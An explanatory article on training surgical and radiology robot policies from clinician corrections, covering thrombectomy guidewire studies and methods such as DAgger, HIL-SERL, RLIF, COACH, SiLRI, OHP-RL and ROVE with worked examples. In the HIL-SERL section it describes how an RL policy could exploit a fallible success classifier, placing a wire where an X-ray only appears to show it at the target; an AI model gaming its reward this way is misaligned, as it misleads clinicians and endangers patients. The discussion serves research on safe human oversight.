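# Clinician corrections in reinforcement learning for surgery and radiology

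## What it means to correct a policy during a procedure

Some robots and image-analysis programs in surgery and radiology follow a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. A clinician can correct such a system by taking over the instrument, moving an ultrasound probe back into position, or clicking on a part of a tumour that the software missed. Some corrections change only the current action. Others also change the policy, either through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial guided by a numerical reward, or through imitation learning, which is training to reproduce an expert's actions. Papers use terms like "online" and "real-time" for both kinds of correction, although only some can improve the system in time to help the current patient.

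### A guidewire at a fork

Mechanical thrombectomy treats strokes caused by a clot blocking a large artery of the brain. The clinician threads a guidewire from an artery in the groin, through the aorta and the neck, towards the clot, following the wire on live X-ray images (fluoroscopy). The clinician can push, pull or twist the near end of the wire, and must judge from the images what the far end is doing. On the right side of the body, the path soon forks into the common carotid artery, which leads to the head, and the subclavian artery, which leads to the arm. Wires often go into the subclavian artery instead of the carotid.

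In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) used a policy to steer the wire through this part of the route. Their robot gripped the wire and moved it through a phantom (an artificial model of the vessels) they had 3D-printed from patient scans. Thirteen people took part, ten of them specialists in this kind of procedure. In one mode they tried, the operator held down a red button to let the policy steer and released it to steer with a hand controller.

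Suppose the policy is pushing the wire towards the arm. Tracking software locates three points near the wire's tip in the latest X-ray image. The policy receives the coordinates of these points, the target's location, the wire's earlier positions and the previous action. RL texts call the situation at a given moment the *state*. These numbers are only a partial observation of the state because they include no map of the vessel walls. The policy uses them to compute an *action*, which consists of a rotation speed of up to 180 degrees per second and a travel speed of up to 40 millimetres per second. The robot moves the wire accordingly, and the next image starts the cycle again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this cycle See-Think-Act in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

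The operator, watching the same X-ray, notices where the tip is heading and lets go of the button, which switches the motors to the hand controller. The operator draws the wire back, twists it, enters the carotid and may then press the button again. This is a takeover, a correction in which the clinician controls the instrument in place of the policy. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes evaluative feedback, on how well a system is doing, from corrective feedback, on how to do better. The steering in a takeover is corrective feedback, and letting go of the button is close to evaluative feedback, though it is ambiguous because an operator may let go for other reasons.

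On its own, the policy reached its target in 23% of 200 runs in the phantom. When operators chose when to hand over control and when to take it back, 97% of runs succeeded. The corrections made up for a weak policy, but there is little sign that the policy helped the clinicians, who succeeded in 95% of runs when they drove the robot without it and in every run when they moved the wire by hand. The median time was about 29 seconds by hand and 64 with the robot.

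Human operators also take wrong turns. In another phantom study, *A Compact Top-Loading Robot for Endovascular Interventions* (2026), operators entered an unintended branch five times by hand and eight times with a robot. People back out and try again, but the policy that Fischer and colleagues tested could not. Every unaided run that included a wrong turn failed.

### Where the policy comes from

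No *reward* has appeared in the story so far, because the reward belongs to training, and this policy had trained only in a computer simulation. An earlier paper from the same group, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, gives a typical formula for the reward at each step:

reward = −0.00015 − 0.001 × (change in path length) + 1 if the tip has reached the target

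Path length is the distance from the tip to the target, measured along the middle of the arteries. Each step carries a small penalty to discourage delay. Shortening the path adds a small reward, lengthening it subtracts one, and reaching the target adds by far the largest reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a whole run.

Under this formula, if the wire goes five centimetres into the arm's artery at the fork and comes back out, it loses reward on the way in and regains it on the way out. Apart from any discounting of later rewards, the only penalty is for the time the detour takes. At top speed, and at the simulation's rate of 200 steps in about 27 seconds, that penalty is about 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for arriving. A clinician would mind the detour far more, since a wire scraping along the wrong vessel can injure it. Fischer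 and colleagues cite complication rates for thrombectomy of 1% for perforation of a vessel, 2% for a tear in its wall and 9% for fragments of clot travelling onward.

One can add a penalty for force, as Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) did in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*. They subtracted reward whenever the tip pressed harder than 0.85 newtons. In simulated vessels not used in training, average force fell, but the effect on success depended on the rest of the reward formula, which shows how hard it is to write down what a careful clinician wants. Success dropped from 93% to 78% with a reward like the one above, but rose from 88% to 96% with a reward that also drew on human demonstrations.

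During training, the algorithm records what the system observed at each step, what it did and what reward followed. It stores these records in a *replay buffer* and reuses them repeatedly to improve the policy. Fischer and colleagues used a buffer that held up to a million entries. The records do not have to come from the policy being trained. Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) first filled a buffer with runs by five other policies, one for each leg of the route, with 250 runs from each. A clinician's takeover could also be stored in such a buffer, and many methods for learning from corrections build on that possibility.

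Imitation learning trains a policy on examples instead of a reward. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 160 demonstrations of one small task, in which an assistant grabs the thread after a stitch, pulls it and lets go, and trained policies to do the same. The method's weakness is that demonstrations may not show how to recover from a mistake. If every expert in the recordings went straight into the carotid at the fork, the data contain nothing about getting out of the subclavian. An RL policy will have entered the subclavian by mistake many times during training, and may have found the way out. A correction fills the gap in the demonstrations because it shows what an expert does in a situation that the policy itself caused.

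It is not settled whether imitation or reinforcement learning (RL) does better. According to *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), about 64% of studies on autonomous navigation inside blood vessels use RL, often with expert recordings as a starting point. In *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025) compared the two on predicting which instrument would do what to which tissue, using 50 videos of gallbladder removal. When predicting ten seconds ahead, imitation scored 29.2% on a standard measure of precision. RL versions trained without imitation's help in prediction scored far lower, one of them 3.1%. But the score measured agreement with the surgeon's next action in the video, so a policy that chose a different but equally good action would lose marks. Boels and colleagues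 concede that the test favours imitation.

### Three things "real-time correction" can mean

When the operator lets go of the button and steers the wire out of the subclavian, they make an *action correction*, which changes the wire's course but not the policy. The policy is as likely as before to make the same mistake at the next fork or with the next patient.

A *within-procedure update* changes the policy's parameters before the current procedure ends. For example, if a clinician took over to steer a guidewire through a fork in a vessel and the wire later slipped back, the updated policy would steer the second approach. In a *between-procedure update*, the system records the takeover and someone retrains the policy after the procedure, so only later patients can benefit.

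The system that Fischer and colleagues built allows only action corrections, for reasons that apply more generally. The first is that it has no reward to learn from. In simulation, the computer has the position of every artery and can measure the path to the target, but in the phantom it has only three points on an X-ray. Robertshaw and colleagues, in their 2025 simulation study, present this as a convenience, because a trained policy needs no reward and the clinic therefore needs no extra equipment to measure one. But without a reward, this kind of RL cannot continue unchanged in the clinic.

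A correction also provides very little experience compared with the eight million steps on which the policy was trained. A run in the phantom could last four minutes at most, or about 1,800 steps at the simulation's rate, and the part containing the correction may be only a few dozen. Training took some 11 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, whereas the experiment ran on a notebook computer. Retraining between procedures would avoid the time pressure, and the notebook did log the runs, but the study kept the policy fixed throughout. Even if these problems were solved, someone would have to decide whether an altered policy is safe to use on the patient it has just learned from. That decision is still some way off for thrombectomy. *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (2026) states that no test of autonomous navigation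 in a living body was known as of August 2026.

The cleanest comparison between updating a policy during a session and updating it afterward comes from outside medicine. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot fold towels, hang them up, pack a chain into a box and insert screwdriver bits, while a person took over when it went wrong. One version of the system retrained during the session. The other collected takeovers with a fixed policy for the same length of time, then trained for the same number of updates. In 20 unaided attempts at each task, the two versions tied on one task, and the version that learned during the session had one or two more successes on the other three. With so few attempts, those differences are too small to show that either version was better. Learning during the session made the improvement available sooner, in under an hour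 per task, but not clearly larger.

Updating the policy sooner is a convenience when the task involves towels, but it may be the main purpose when the task involves a patient, since only a within-procedure update can help the person whose procedure produced the correction. However, Gu and colleagues let a new version of the policy take over only between attempts, never in the middle of one. An operation with thirty similar stitches has many gaps between attempts. A procedure that consists of a single one-minute pass of a guidewire has none, so the same software could update the policy only between procedures.

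A paper's title does not always make clear which kind of correction was used. In *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a silicone phantom of the renal arteries. Whenever the catheter reached a fork, a separate controller turned it to match a pose that an expert had selected, while the policy continued training. The corrections probably came from the expert's earlier choices rather than from an expert at the controls. According to the system description, the software fetches the pose from a predefined library, and the paper lists online expert feedback as a future direction.

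### Where the same loop occurs

Catheter and guidewire work under X-ray is one of several tasks with this structure. In robotic surgery, the policy may move an instrument, and the surgeon corrects it by taking the controls or telling it what to do. The policy may also move the camera. Gomaa, Feld and colleagues (2023), in *Teach Me How to Learn*, point out that surgeons using a microscope have to adjust it by hand to change the view, which briefly interrupts the operation each time. They imagine a robot that learns such jobs as an apprentice would, from demonstrations and then from the surgeon's comments. A poor camera movement leaves the surgeon without a clear view, which is usually less serious than a poor cut but can quickly become serious.

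In robotic ultrasound, the policy's observation is the current image, often along with the force between probe and skin, and its actions are sliding, tilting or pressing the probe. A sonographer who sees the organ drifting out of view can push the probe back.

Interactive image analysis uses the same loop without a robot. The software proposes an outline of a structure on a scan, such as a tumour. The radiologist clicks on a region that it missed, and the software redraws the outline. The observation is now the scan plus the click, and the action is the new outline. The policy may or may not have changed between the two outlines.

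A clinician correcting a policy during a procedure has much less time than a radiologist correcting an outline on a stored scan. A wrong outline does no harm until someone acts on it, and the radiologist can undo it, think, or fetch a colleague. If the software needs ten seconds to retrain after a click, the radiologist just waits. A guidewire at its top speed of 40 millimetres per second travels two centimetres in the half second that a person might take to react, and nobody can undo a perforated artery. The safest default also differs, because image software can wait for the next click, whereas a wire left in the wrong vessel still has to come out while the stroke continues and the X-ray runs. Radiologists also work under time pressure when they read an emergency scan, but on a scale of minutes.

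### Why put an expert in the loop

The idea predates these robots. Andreas Holzinger, a medical informatics researcher at Graz, made the case for it in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016), which later work often takes as a starting point. He wrote that most of his colleagues were trying to take people out of the loop, with self-driving cars as their model, but that features of medicine made this a poor goal.

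One problem was that many important events are rare. Automatic methods need many examples, and for some diseases these do not exist. Holzinger's example was CADASIL, an inherited cause of stroke that affects about 5 in 100,000 people. A doctor can learn from a handful of cases and apply knowledge from others, so he proposed that doctors influence the algorithm step by step during training. In ordinary practice, experts only labeled data beforehand and checked results at the end.

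Holzinger also argued that medical goals are hard to express as numbers. RL needs a reward at each step, and in medicine a numerical one is often unavailable or arbitrary. An expert can still say which of two actions is better, and Holzinger described earlier work that used such comparisons to train a system in a simulation of cancer treatment. The guidewire reward, which barely changes after a brief wrong turn, is a small example of this problem.

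The argument that people now make first, that trial and error is dangerous, comes from the surgical literature, not from Holzinger. Boels and colleagues write that mistakes are crucial for improving technique but that trial and error has to happen in simulation, not on patients. The guidewire policy, for example, began its training with 500,000 steps of purely random pushing and twisting, which no one would allow in a patient's artery. An expert's corrections can steer learning away from the worst of these movements, but they cannot make random exploration acceptable in a patient.

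The vocabulary has grown since 2016. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, distinguishes a human *in* the loop, without whom the system does not act, from a human *on* the loop, who watches and may step in. The red button puts the operator in the loop, since the policy moves nothing unless someone holds the button down. It does not make the operator a teacher, the role Holzinger had hoped the human would have.

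Holzinger acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence that his proposal worked, and that experiments were hard to repeat because doctors can't be copied the way algorithms can. Repeating experiments is still difficult. Fischer and colleagues studied one task in one model of one patient's arteries, and by their own count, the specialists they recruited made up almost a tenth of the United Kingdom's workforce in the field.

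## How a correction changes the policy

When operators took over from the policy in the thrombectomy phantom, the software logged their steering but didn't use it to update the policy. To learn from a correction, software has to store it, compute a loss or a reward from it, and adjust the policy's parameters to lower the loss or raise the reward. Researchers have developed several rules for doing this, and the same correction can change the policy differently depending on which rule is used.

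To see the differences, suppose a policy chooses at each step whether to advance the instrument 2 mm, hold it still or withdraw it 1 mm, with current probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Real policies mostly choose from a continuous range of movements, but three options keep the arithmetic simple. In situation s₁, the policy advances the instrument 2 mm, which leads to situation s₂. There it would advance another 2 mm, but the clinician takes over and withdraws the instrument 1 mm, which leads to s₃.

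### Copying what the clinician did

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses only recorded demonstrations. Once a slip takes the policy into a situation that they do not cover, its errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this effect. If each step of a task carries a penalty of at most 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations in the demonstrations, then over T steps the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. For a guidewire run of 200 steps and one disagreement in a thousand situations, the bound is 40.

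Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice about situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In the example, DAgger stores the pair (s₂, withdraw 1 mm). The loss is −log π(withdraw | s₂), where π is the probability the policy gives an action. The loss is 2.3 when the probability of withdrawing is 10%, and zero when the policy is certain to withdraw. If the policy has one adjustable score per action, one training step of size 1 raises the probability of withdrawing from 10% to 31% and lowers the probability of advancing from 60% to 41%. For a policy that outputs a distance, a common loss is the squared error, which here is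 (2 − (−1))² = 9. Training then shifts the output from +2 towards −1.

The software can learn from each new batch of answers as it arrives instead of retraining from scratch, which matters if a clinician has to wait for the update. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger's guarantees also hold for suitable methods that learn this way, such as gradient descent.

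The guarantee itself has this form:

policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε measures disagreement with the expert in the situations that the policy reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. With u at 5, the 40 in the guidewire example falls to 1, plus the constant. But u is small only if the expert can recover from the mistake, which may be true of a wire in the wrong vessel but is not true of a perforated artery. In the worst case, u grows with T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

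DAgger is awkward for human experts. In DAgger's simplest form, the instrument would still make the second 2 mm push, and the clinician's withdrawal would be recorded in the dataset but not carried out. Another version makes a weighted random choice at every step between the expert's action and the policy's, which can feel to the expert like a lag in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both versions make the expert's answers worse. In their human-gated version, the expert takes control when the policy gets into trouble and keeps it until the situation is safe. Only the expert's actions during takeovers enter the dataset. The stored pair and the loss are the same as before, but the instrument carries out the withdrawal.

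Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the methods started from 10,000 recorded driving actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds, retraining between rounds. On the real car, the human-gated version had no collisions and never left the road. Ordinary DAgger and cloning each had one collision, and they left the road once and six times respectively. The researchers say this is too little driving for firm conclusions. They also rule the method out wherever the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger, which may exclude the faster parts of catheter work.

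Copying also limits the policy, because the loss does not reward doing better than the clinician. If a clinician withdraws in nine out of ten situations like s₂ and wrongly pushes on in the tenth, a perfect copy also pushes on one time in ten. Averaging over many corrections can reduce the effect of a shaky hand, but it does not remove consistent errors. If the clinician always withdraws 1 mm where 0.5 mm would be enough, the policy will too.

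Adding RL does not remove this ceiling if the reward is still resemblance to the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses such a reward. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action in a given situation came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy trains by RL on a reward that rises with D, commonly −log(1 − D). If D is 0.9 for withdrawing at s₂ and 0.1 for advancing, the rewards are 2.3 and 0.1. The two networks train in alternation, ideally until the discriminator does no better than chance. Because RL maximizes total reward over a whole run, a GAIL policy can learn to return to situations the expert visits, which cloning does not teach. The original method uses a fixed set of demonstrations, though one could add takeovers to it.

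### Learning from what happened next

RL can pass the expert's level when its reward measures whether the task succeeded. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced an algorithm, usually called SAC, that many robotics researchers use for this. It trains two networks. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The *actor* is the policy. The critic learns from stored steps of the form (s, a, r, s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next situation. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

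r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose at s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The actor shifts its probabilities to make

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

as large as possible on average. The log term is a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by α, which keeps the policy trying alternatives.

SAC is *off-policy*, so it can learn from a clinician's takeover stored in its replay buffer. The action a′ in the formula comes from the current policy, but a can come from anyone. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists off-policy reuse of earlier data among the algorithm's three key ingredients.

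*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built on a variant of SAC with two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer stores experience from training. When a person takes over with a 3D mouse, their actions go into both buffers, while the policy's own actions go only into the RL buffer. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer.

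In the example, the push (s₁, advance 2 mm, 0, s₂) goes into the RL buffer, and the withdrawal (s₂, withdraw 1 mm, 0, s₃) goes into both the RL buffer and the demonstration buffer. The rewards are zero because the task is not finished. The second push is not stored because it never happened. Because the withdrawal is in both buffers, the algorithm would draw it 21 times as often in training as one of the policy's own steps if the demonstration buffer held 2,500 steps and the RL buffer held 50,000.

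Neither entry marks the withdrawal as right, and it gains value only if success follows. Suppose the task succeeds ten steps later, for a reward of 1, and γ is 0.97. Over many updates, the critic passes this value back one step at a time, until Q(s₂, withdraw) is about 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74. HIL-SERL leaves the unpredictability bonus out of the critic's sum. If earlier attempts gave advancing a value of 0.2 and holding still a value of 0.5, and α is 0.1, the policy eventually chooses withdrawal 91% of the time. Now suppose that in a later attempt the policy happens to hold still at s₂, and the task succeeds in seven steps. The value of holding still rises to 0.81, and the policy comes to choose it two times in three. Training the policy only to copy the withdrawal would not have rewarded it for finding this better action.

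All of this depends on recognising success correctly. HIL-SERL uses an image classifier, typically trained on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, that is more than 95% accurate in tests. The classifier checks every step, so even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, report that such classifiers still make many mistakes in live use, so they had the operator correct wrong classifications and retrained the classifier during the session.

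Such mistakes are worse for RL than for imitation learning because an RL policy learns to produce whatever the classifier accepts. An X-ray image is flat, so a wire in a vessel that passes in front of the target can appear to have reached it. An RL policy rewarded on that image could learn to put the wire there every time. Luo, Xu and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training becomes unstable.

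The researchers tested HIL-SERL on general robot tasks, none of them surgical, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. The policy learned live on the real robot. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The finished policies never failed in 100 unaided attempts at each of twelve tasks. On ten of the tasks, the researchers also trained a policy with human-gated DAgger, which copies the human's actions, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. The DAgger policies succeeded 54% of the time on average and took about 10 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.6 for HIL-SERL. The comparison slightly favours RL, which had the success classifier as an extra source of human knowledge, but the gap is very large.

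Live corrections mattered on some tasks and not others. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

A hundred successes in a row are less reassuring to a surgeon than they sound, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, three times the rate of perforation in thrombectomy. The robot also practised with partly random movements, while a controller kept them from doing damage. An artery is harder to protect in this way than a motherboard, and injuring one does more harm.

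### Treating the takeover as a penalty

When no one can build a reliable success detector, takeovers can supply the reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary off-policy RL with these rewards.

In the example, advancing from s₁ gets a reward of −1 and the withdrawal gets 0. If holding still or withdrawing at s₁ would not have led to a takeover, both have a value of 0, while advancing has a value of −1. With α at 0.1, the policy almost never advances from s₁ and chooses equally often between holding still and withdrawing. If every option at s₁ leads to a takeover, the penalty passes back to the previous step, and the policy learns to avoid s₁.

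The expert therefore needs to recognise trouble but does not need to be good at recovering from it. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting so close.

They express the advantage as a pair of bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy:

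DAgger's shortfall ≤ (V\* − V_expert) + c

RLIF's shortfall ≤ the smaller of (V\* − V_expert) and (V\* − V_ref), + c

V\* is the value of the best possible policy, V_expert is the value of the expert's own actions, and V_ref is the value of the standard the expert uses to decide when to step in. The term c is the same in both guarantees. People can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. In those cases, V_ref is higher than V_expert and RLIF has the better guarantee.

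The simulations match this assumption closely, because the researchers built artificial experts that acted badly but mostly knew when to step in. When the task was to make a one-legged figure hop and the expert scored roughly 15% of the reference score, the RLIF policy scored 108% and the human-gated DAgger policy scored 25%. Good timing made a large difference on some tasks. When a robot hand had to turn a pen and the expert scored about 10%, RLIF scored 64% with well-timed takeovers and 28% with random ones. With a person at the controls of a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success, and it also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

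If a surgeon takes the controls to let a trainee practise, RLIF penalises the policy's last action even if it was good. A policy that never moves scores 0, the same as one that completes the task, unless the clinician also takes over when the policy is idle.

### Scaling the update by praise or blame

A clinician can also correct a policy without touching the instrument, by pressing a button for "good" or "bad". This is evaluative feedback, and COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is a rule for learning from it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced it. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a later version for neural networks, the update has this form:

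change in parameters = step size × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which changing the parameters makes action a more probable in situation s. The feedback, f, is −1, 0 or 1 in the later version. Praise moves the parameters in the direction of the last term, and blame moves them the opposite way.

Suppose the clinician presses "bad" after the 2 mm push from s₁. With a step size of 1, the probability of advancing drops from 60% to 44%. The probability of holding still rises from 30% to 44%, while that of withdrawing rises only from 10% to 12%. Holding still gains more because it was already more likely than withdrawing. The −1 does not indicate which alternative is better, so the policy would need further feedback to learn to withdraw.

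The four rules make quite different use of the two movements:

| Rule | The 2 mm push from s₁ | The 1 mm withdrawal at s₂ | Where the policy moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger and human-gated DAgger | Plays no part in the loss | Serves as the right answer | Towards withdrawing at s₂ |
| HIL-SERL | Enters the RL buffer with reward 0 | Enters both buffers with reward 0 | Towards whatever later leads to success |
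| RLIF | Gets a reward of −1 | Gets a reward of 0 | Away from advancing at s₁ |
| COACH | Gets feedback of −1 | Plays no part | Away from advancing at s₁, mostly towards holding still |

Treating the button presses as an ordinary reward can go wrong, as an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues shows. They asked people online to train a virtual dog by scoring each of its steps from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The first step got an average of +9.8 from people who had earlier watched their dog walk through forbidden squares, but −18.3 from people whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along. People seem to grade an action against what they have come to expect. Such a grade is close to the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of carrying on with the current policy.

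An algorithm that treats such grades as direct measures of how good an action is can unlearn a skill when praise fades. An older method, TAMER, learned from many quick rewards to keep a small wheeled robot still whenever a ball was in view. A single, weaker reward for staying still then lowered TAMER's estimate of that action's value, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any praise, however weak, makes the action more likely.

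Timing is a harder problem. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so COACH credits feedback to an action a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some of it over the steps before that. The guidewire simulation runs at about seven steps a second, so feedback would arrive one to six steps late. Because the delay varies so much, negative feedback meant for a push can be credited to the policy's later attempt to back out.

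MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The algorithm updated at every step, 30 times a second. They report no success rates, and the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage-like kind it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

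### When the correction is only partly right

Human-gated DAgger treats every correction as worth copying. HIL-SERL can learn that a correction was poor, but only through trial and error. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to separate the useful part of a correction from the rest. Their tests used general robot tasks, not surgical ones.

SiLRI, the method of Zhao and colleagues, relies on how consistent people are. It fits a model to the human actions, which gives an average action and a spread for each situation. The policy then minimises

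[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × (distance between π(s) and the average human action)²] ÷ (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is now the policy's chosen movement. The weight λ(s) rises in situations where the policy strays further from the human average than the spread allows, and falls elsewhere. If clinicians at s₂ nearly always withdraw about 1 mm, the spread is small and the policy has to follow them closely. If they sometimes withdraw, sometimes wait and sometimes push on, the policy has more freedom and the critic mostly decides. The weakness is that consistent people can be consistently wrong. If everyone withdraws too far out of habit, the spread is small and SiLRI holds the policy close to the habit.

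The researchers trained SiLRI on eight tasks, updating the policy during each session. The hardest task was hanging a decorative knot on a hook. After about an hour of training, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 unaided attempts, human-gated DAgger in 8 and HIL-SERL in none. When someone moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's successes fell to 8. Across the tasks, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. Plain copying did better than the RL methods in the first ten minutes, which surprised the researchers. They attributed this to a larger workspace, which takes RL longer to explore.

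OHP-RL also makes use of the action that the human rejected. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store what the human did alongside what the policy had proposed, so for the takeover at s₂ the buffer holds both −1 mm and +2 mm. They add a term to SAC's usual objective:

β(s) × (distance from the policy's action to the human's − distance to the rejected one)

Leaving out β, this term is 1 if the policy now advances 1 mm, −1 if it holds still, and −3 if it withdraws 1 or 2 mm. In one dimension, the term pushes the policy in the direction of the correction without setting how far it should go, which suits corrections that are only roughly right.

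The gate β(s) sets how much the correction counts. Its target rises with the critic's value for the human's action minus its value for the policy's current choice. With the values used earlier, the target is 0.63 while the policy still chooses to advance (0.74 against 0.2), and 0.48 once it chooses to hold still (0.74 against 0.81). Since the only reward is 1 for success, the values should stay roughly between 0 and 1 and the target between 0.27 and 0.73, so the gate can reduce a correction's weight but not bring it to zero.

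One task, pressing a bell, is a small example of an incomplete reward, because the robot earned the reward however it pressed the bell. Without the preference term, it tended to rush in from the side, which risked knocking the bell over. Corrections taught it to come down from above. But training the policy on corrections alone, without the task reward, reduced success from 100% to 34%.

On two harder tasks, OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of attempts at pushing a ball, against 46% for SiLRI and 36% for HIL-SERL; at moving a sandbag, OHP-RL succeeded in 68%, SiLRI in 66% and HIL-SERL in 16%. Mo and colleagues do not state how many attempts these percentages represent, so the difference between 68% and 66% may be due to chance. OHP-RL and SiLRI differed more clearly when the operator only steered the robot away from danger, without helping it do the task. OHP-RL's success rate on the sandbag then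 fell to 52% and SiLRI's to 30%.

HIL-SERL never failed in its developers' own tests, but its success rate was 16% and even zero on tasks that other groups chose. SiLRI also did worse when a rival group tested it. Because the tasks and operators differed, these results do not show which method is best. They suggest, however, that a near-perfect score on one group's tasks is a poor predictor of how the method would perform in surgery.

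The third method deals with the moment of takeover. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that an operator controls with their whole body, through motion capture and a headset. Even skilled operators hesitate at first, or pull the hand back while they get used to the robot's pose. A clinician who takes over a catheter might similarly let it slip forward a millimetre before drawing it back, and human-gated DAgger would store that slip as a correct action.

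ROVE divides each rescue into the policy's own run, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. Every step is scored −1, and a further penalty of 500 is applied at the end of the adjustment so that the operator's fumbling counts as part of the failure. The critic, which estimates the total score from each situation, is deliberately optimistic. If half the recordings from a situation finish in 20 steps and half in 60, an ordinary critic would value it at −40. An optimistic critic that weights better-than-expected outcomes nine times as heavily as worse ones would value it at −24, closer to what a good recovery achieves. ROVE then labels the 30% of actions that most exceed expectations as good and the rest as bad, trains the policy on both with their labels, and steers it towards the good ones when it runs.

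The policy learns only between rounds of data collection, so in a hospital it would be updated between procedures. Over three rounds, success at erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 out of 20, and at putting bread in a toaster from 17 to 26 out of 30. Human-gated DAgger, given the same recordings, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained without corrections, and it often hesitated as the operators had. Placing the penalty correctly also seemed to help. In a less favourable set-up of the whiteboard task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as recovery, cut success from 13 to 10 out of 20.

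## Taking over the instrument while a surgical robot learns

Researchers developed most of these learning rules on cars, simulated figures and robot arms that do household or factory jobs. Surgical roboticists have borrowed several of the rules, but they seldom have a person take over while the policy is still training. Many surgical projects described as human-in-the-loop collect the human's input before training, or store it and retrain later. The clearest case of a surgical robot learning while someone corrected it involves a camera.

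### A camera that went on learning

In robot-assisted keyhole surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and arms at the operating table copy the movements with instruments inside the body. Another arm holds the camera. Steering it distracts the surgeon from the operation, so researchers often try to automate it. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, and about 70% of the studies dealt with guiding the camera.

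In *Robot Learning Incorporating Human Interventions in the Real World*, Ou, Zargarzadeh and Tavakoli (2023) trained a policy to control the joints of a robotic camera arm so that the camera kept a moving object in view. The arm was part of the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The policy trained first in simulation and then on the real arm, where a person could take over. These takeovers were meant to speed up training and to prevent the worst failure in this task, losing sight of the object.

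Suppose the object drifts towards the left edge of the picture while the policy turns the camera right, and the person takes over and turns it left. This action correction keeps the object in view, so the policy can still learn from the next steps. The takeover can also change the policy through GAIL, which the researchers combined with ordinary RL. The policy gets extra reward for turning left, as the person did, when the object is near the left edge. It still gets the ordinary reward for tracking, so it can depart from the person's example where another movement tracks better.

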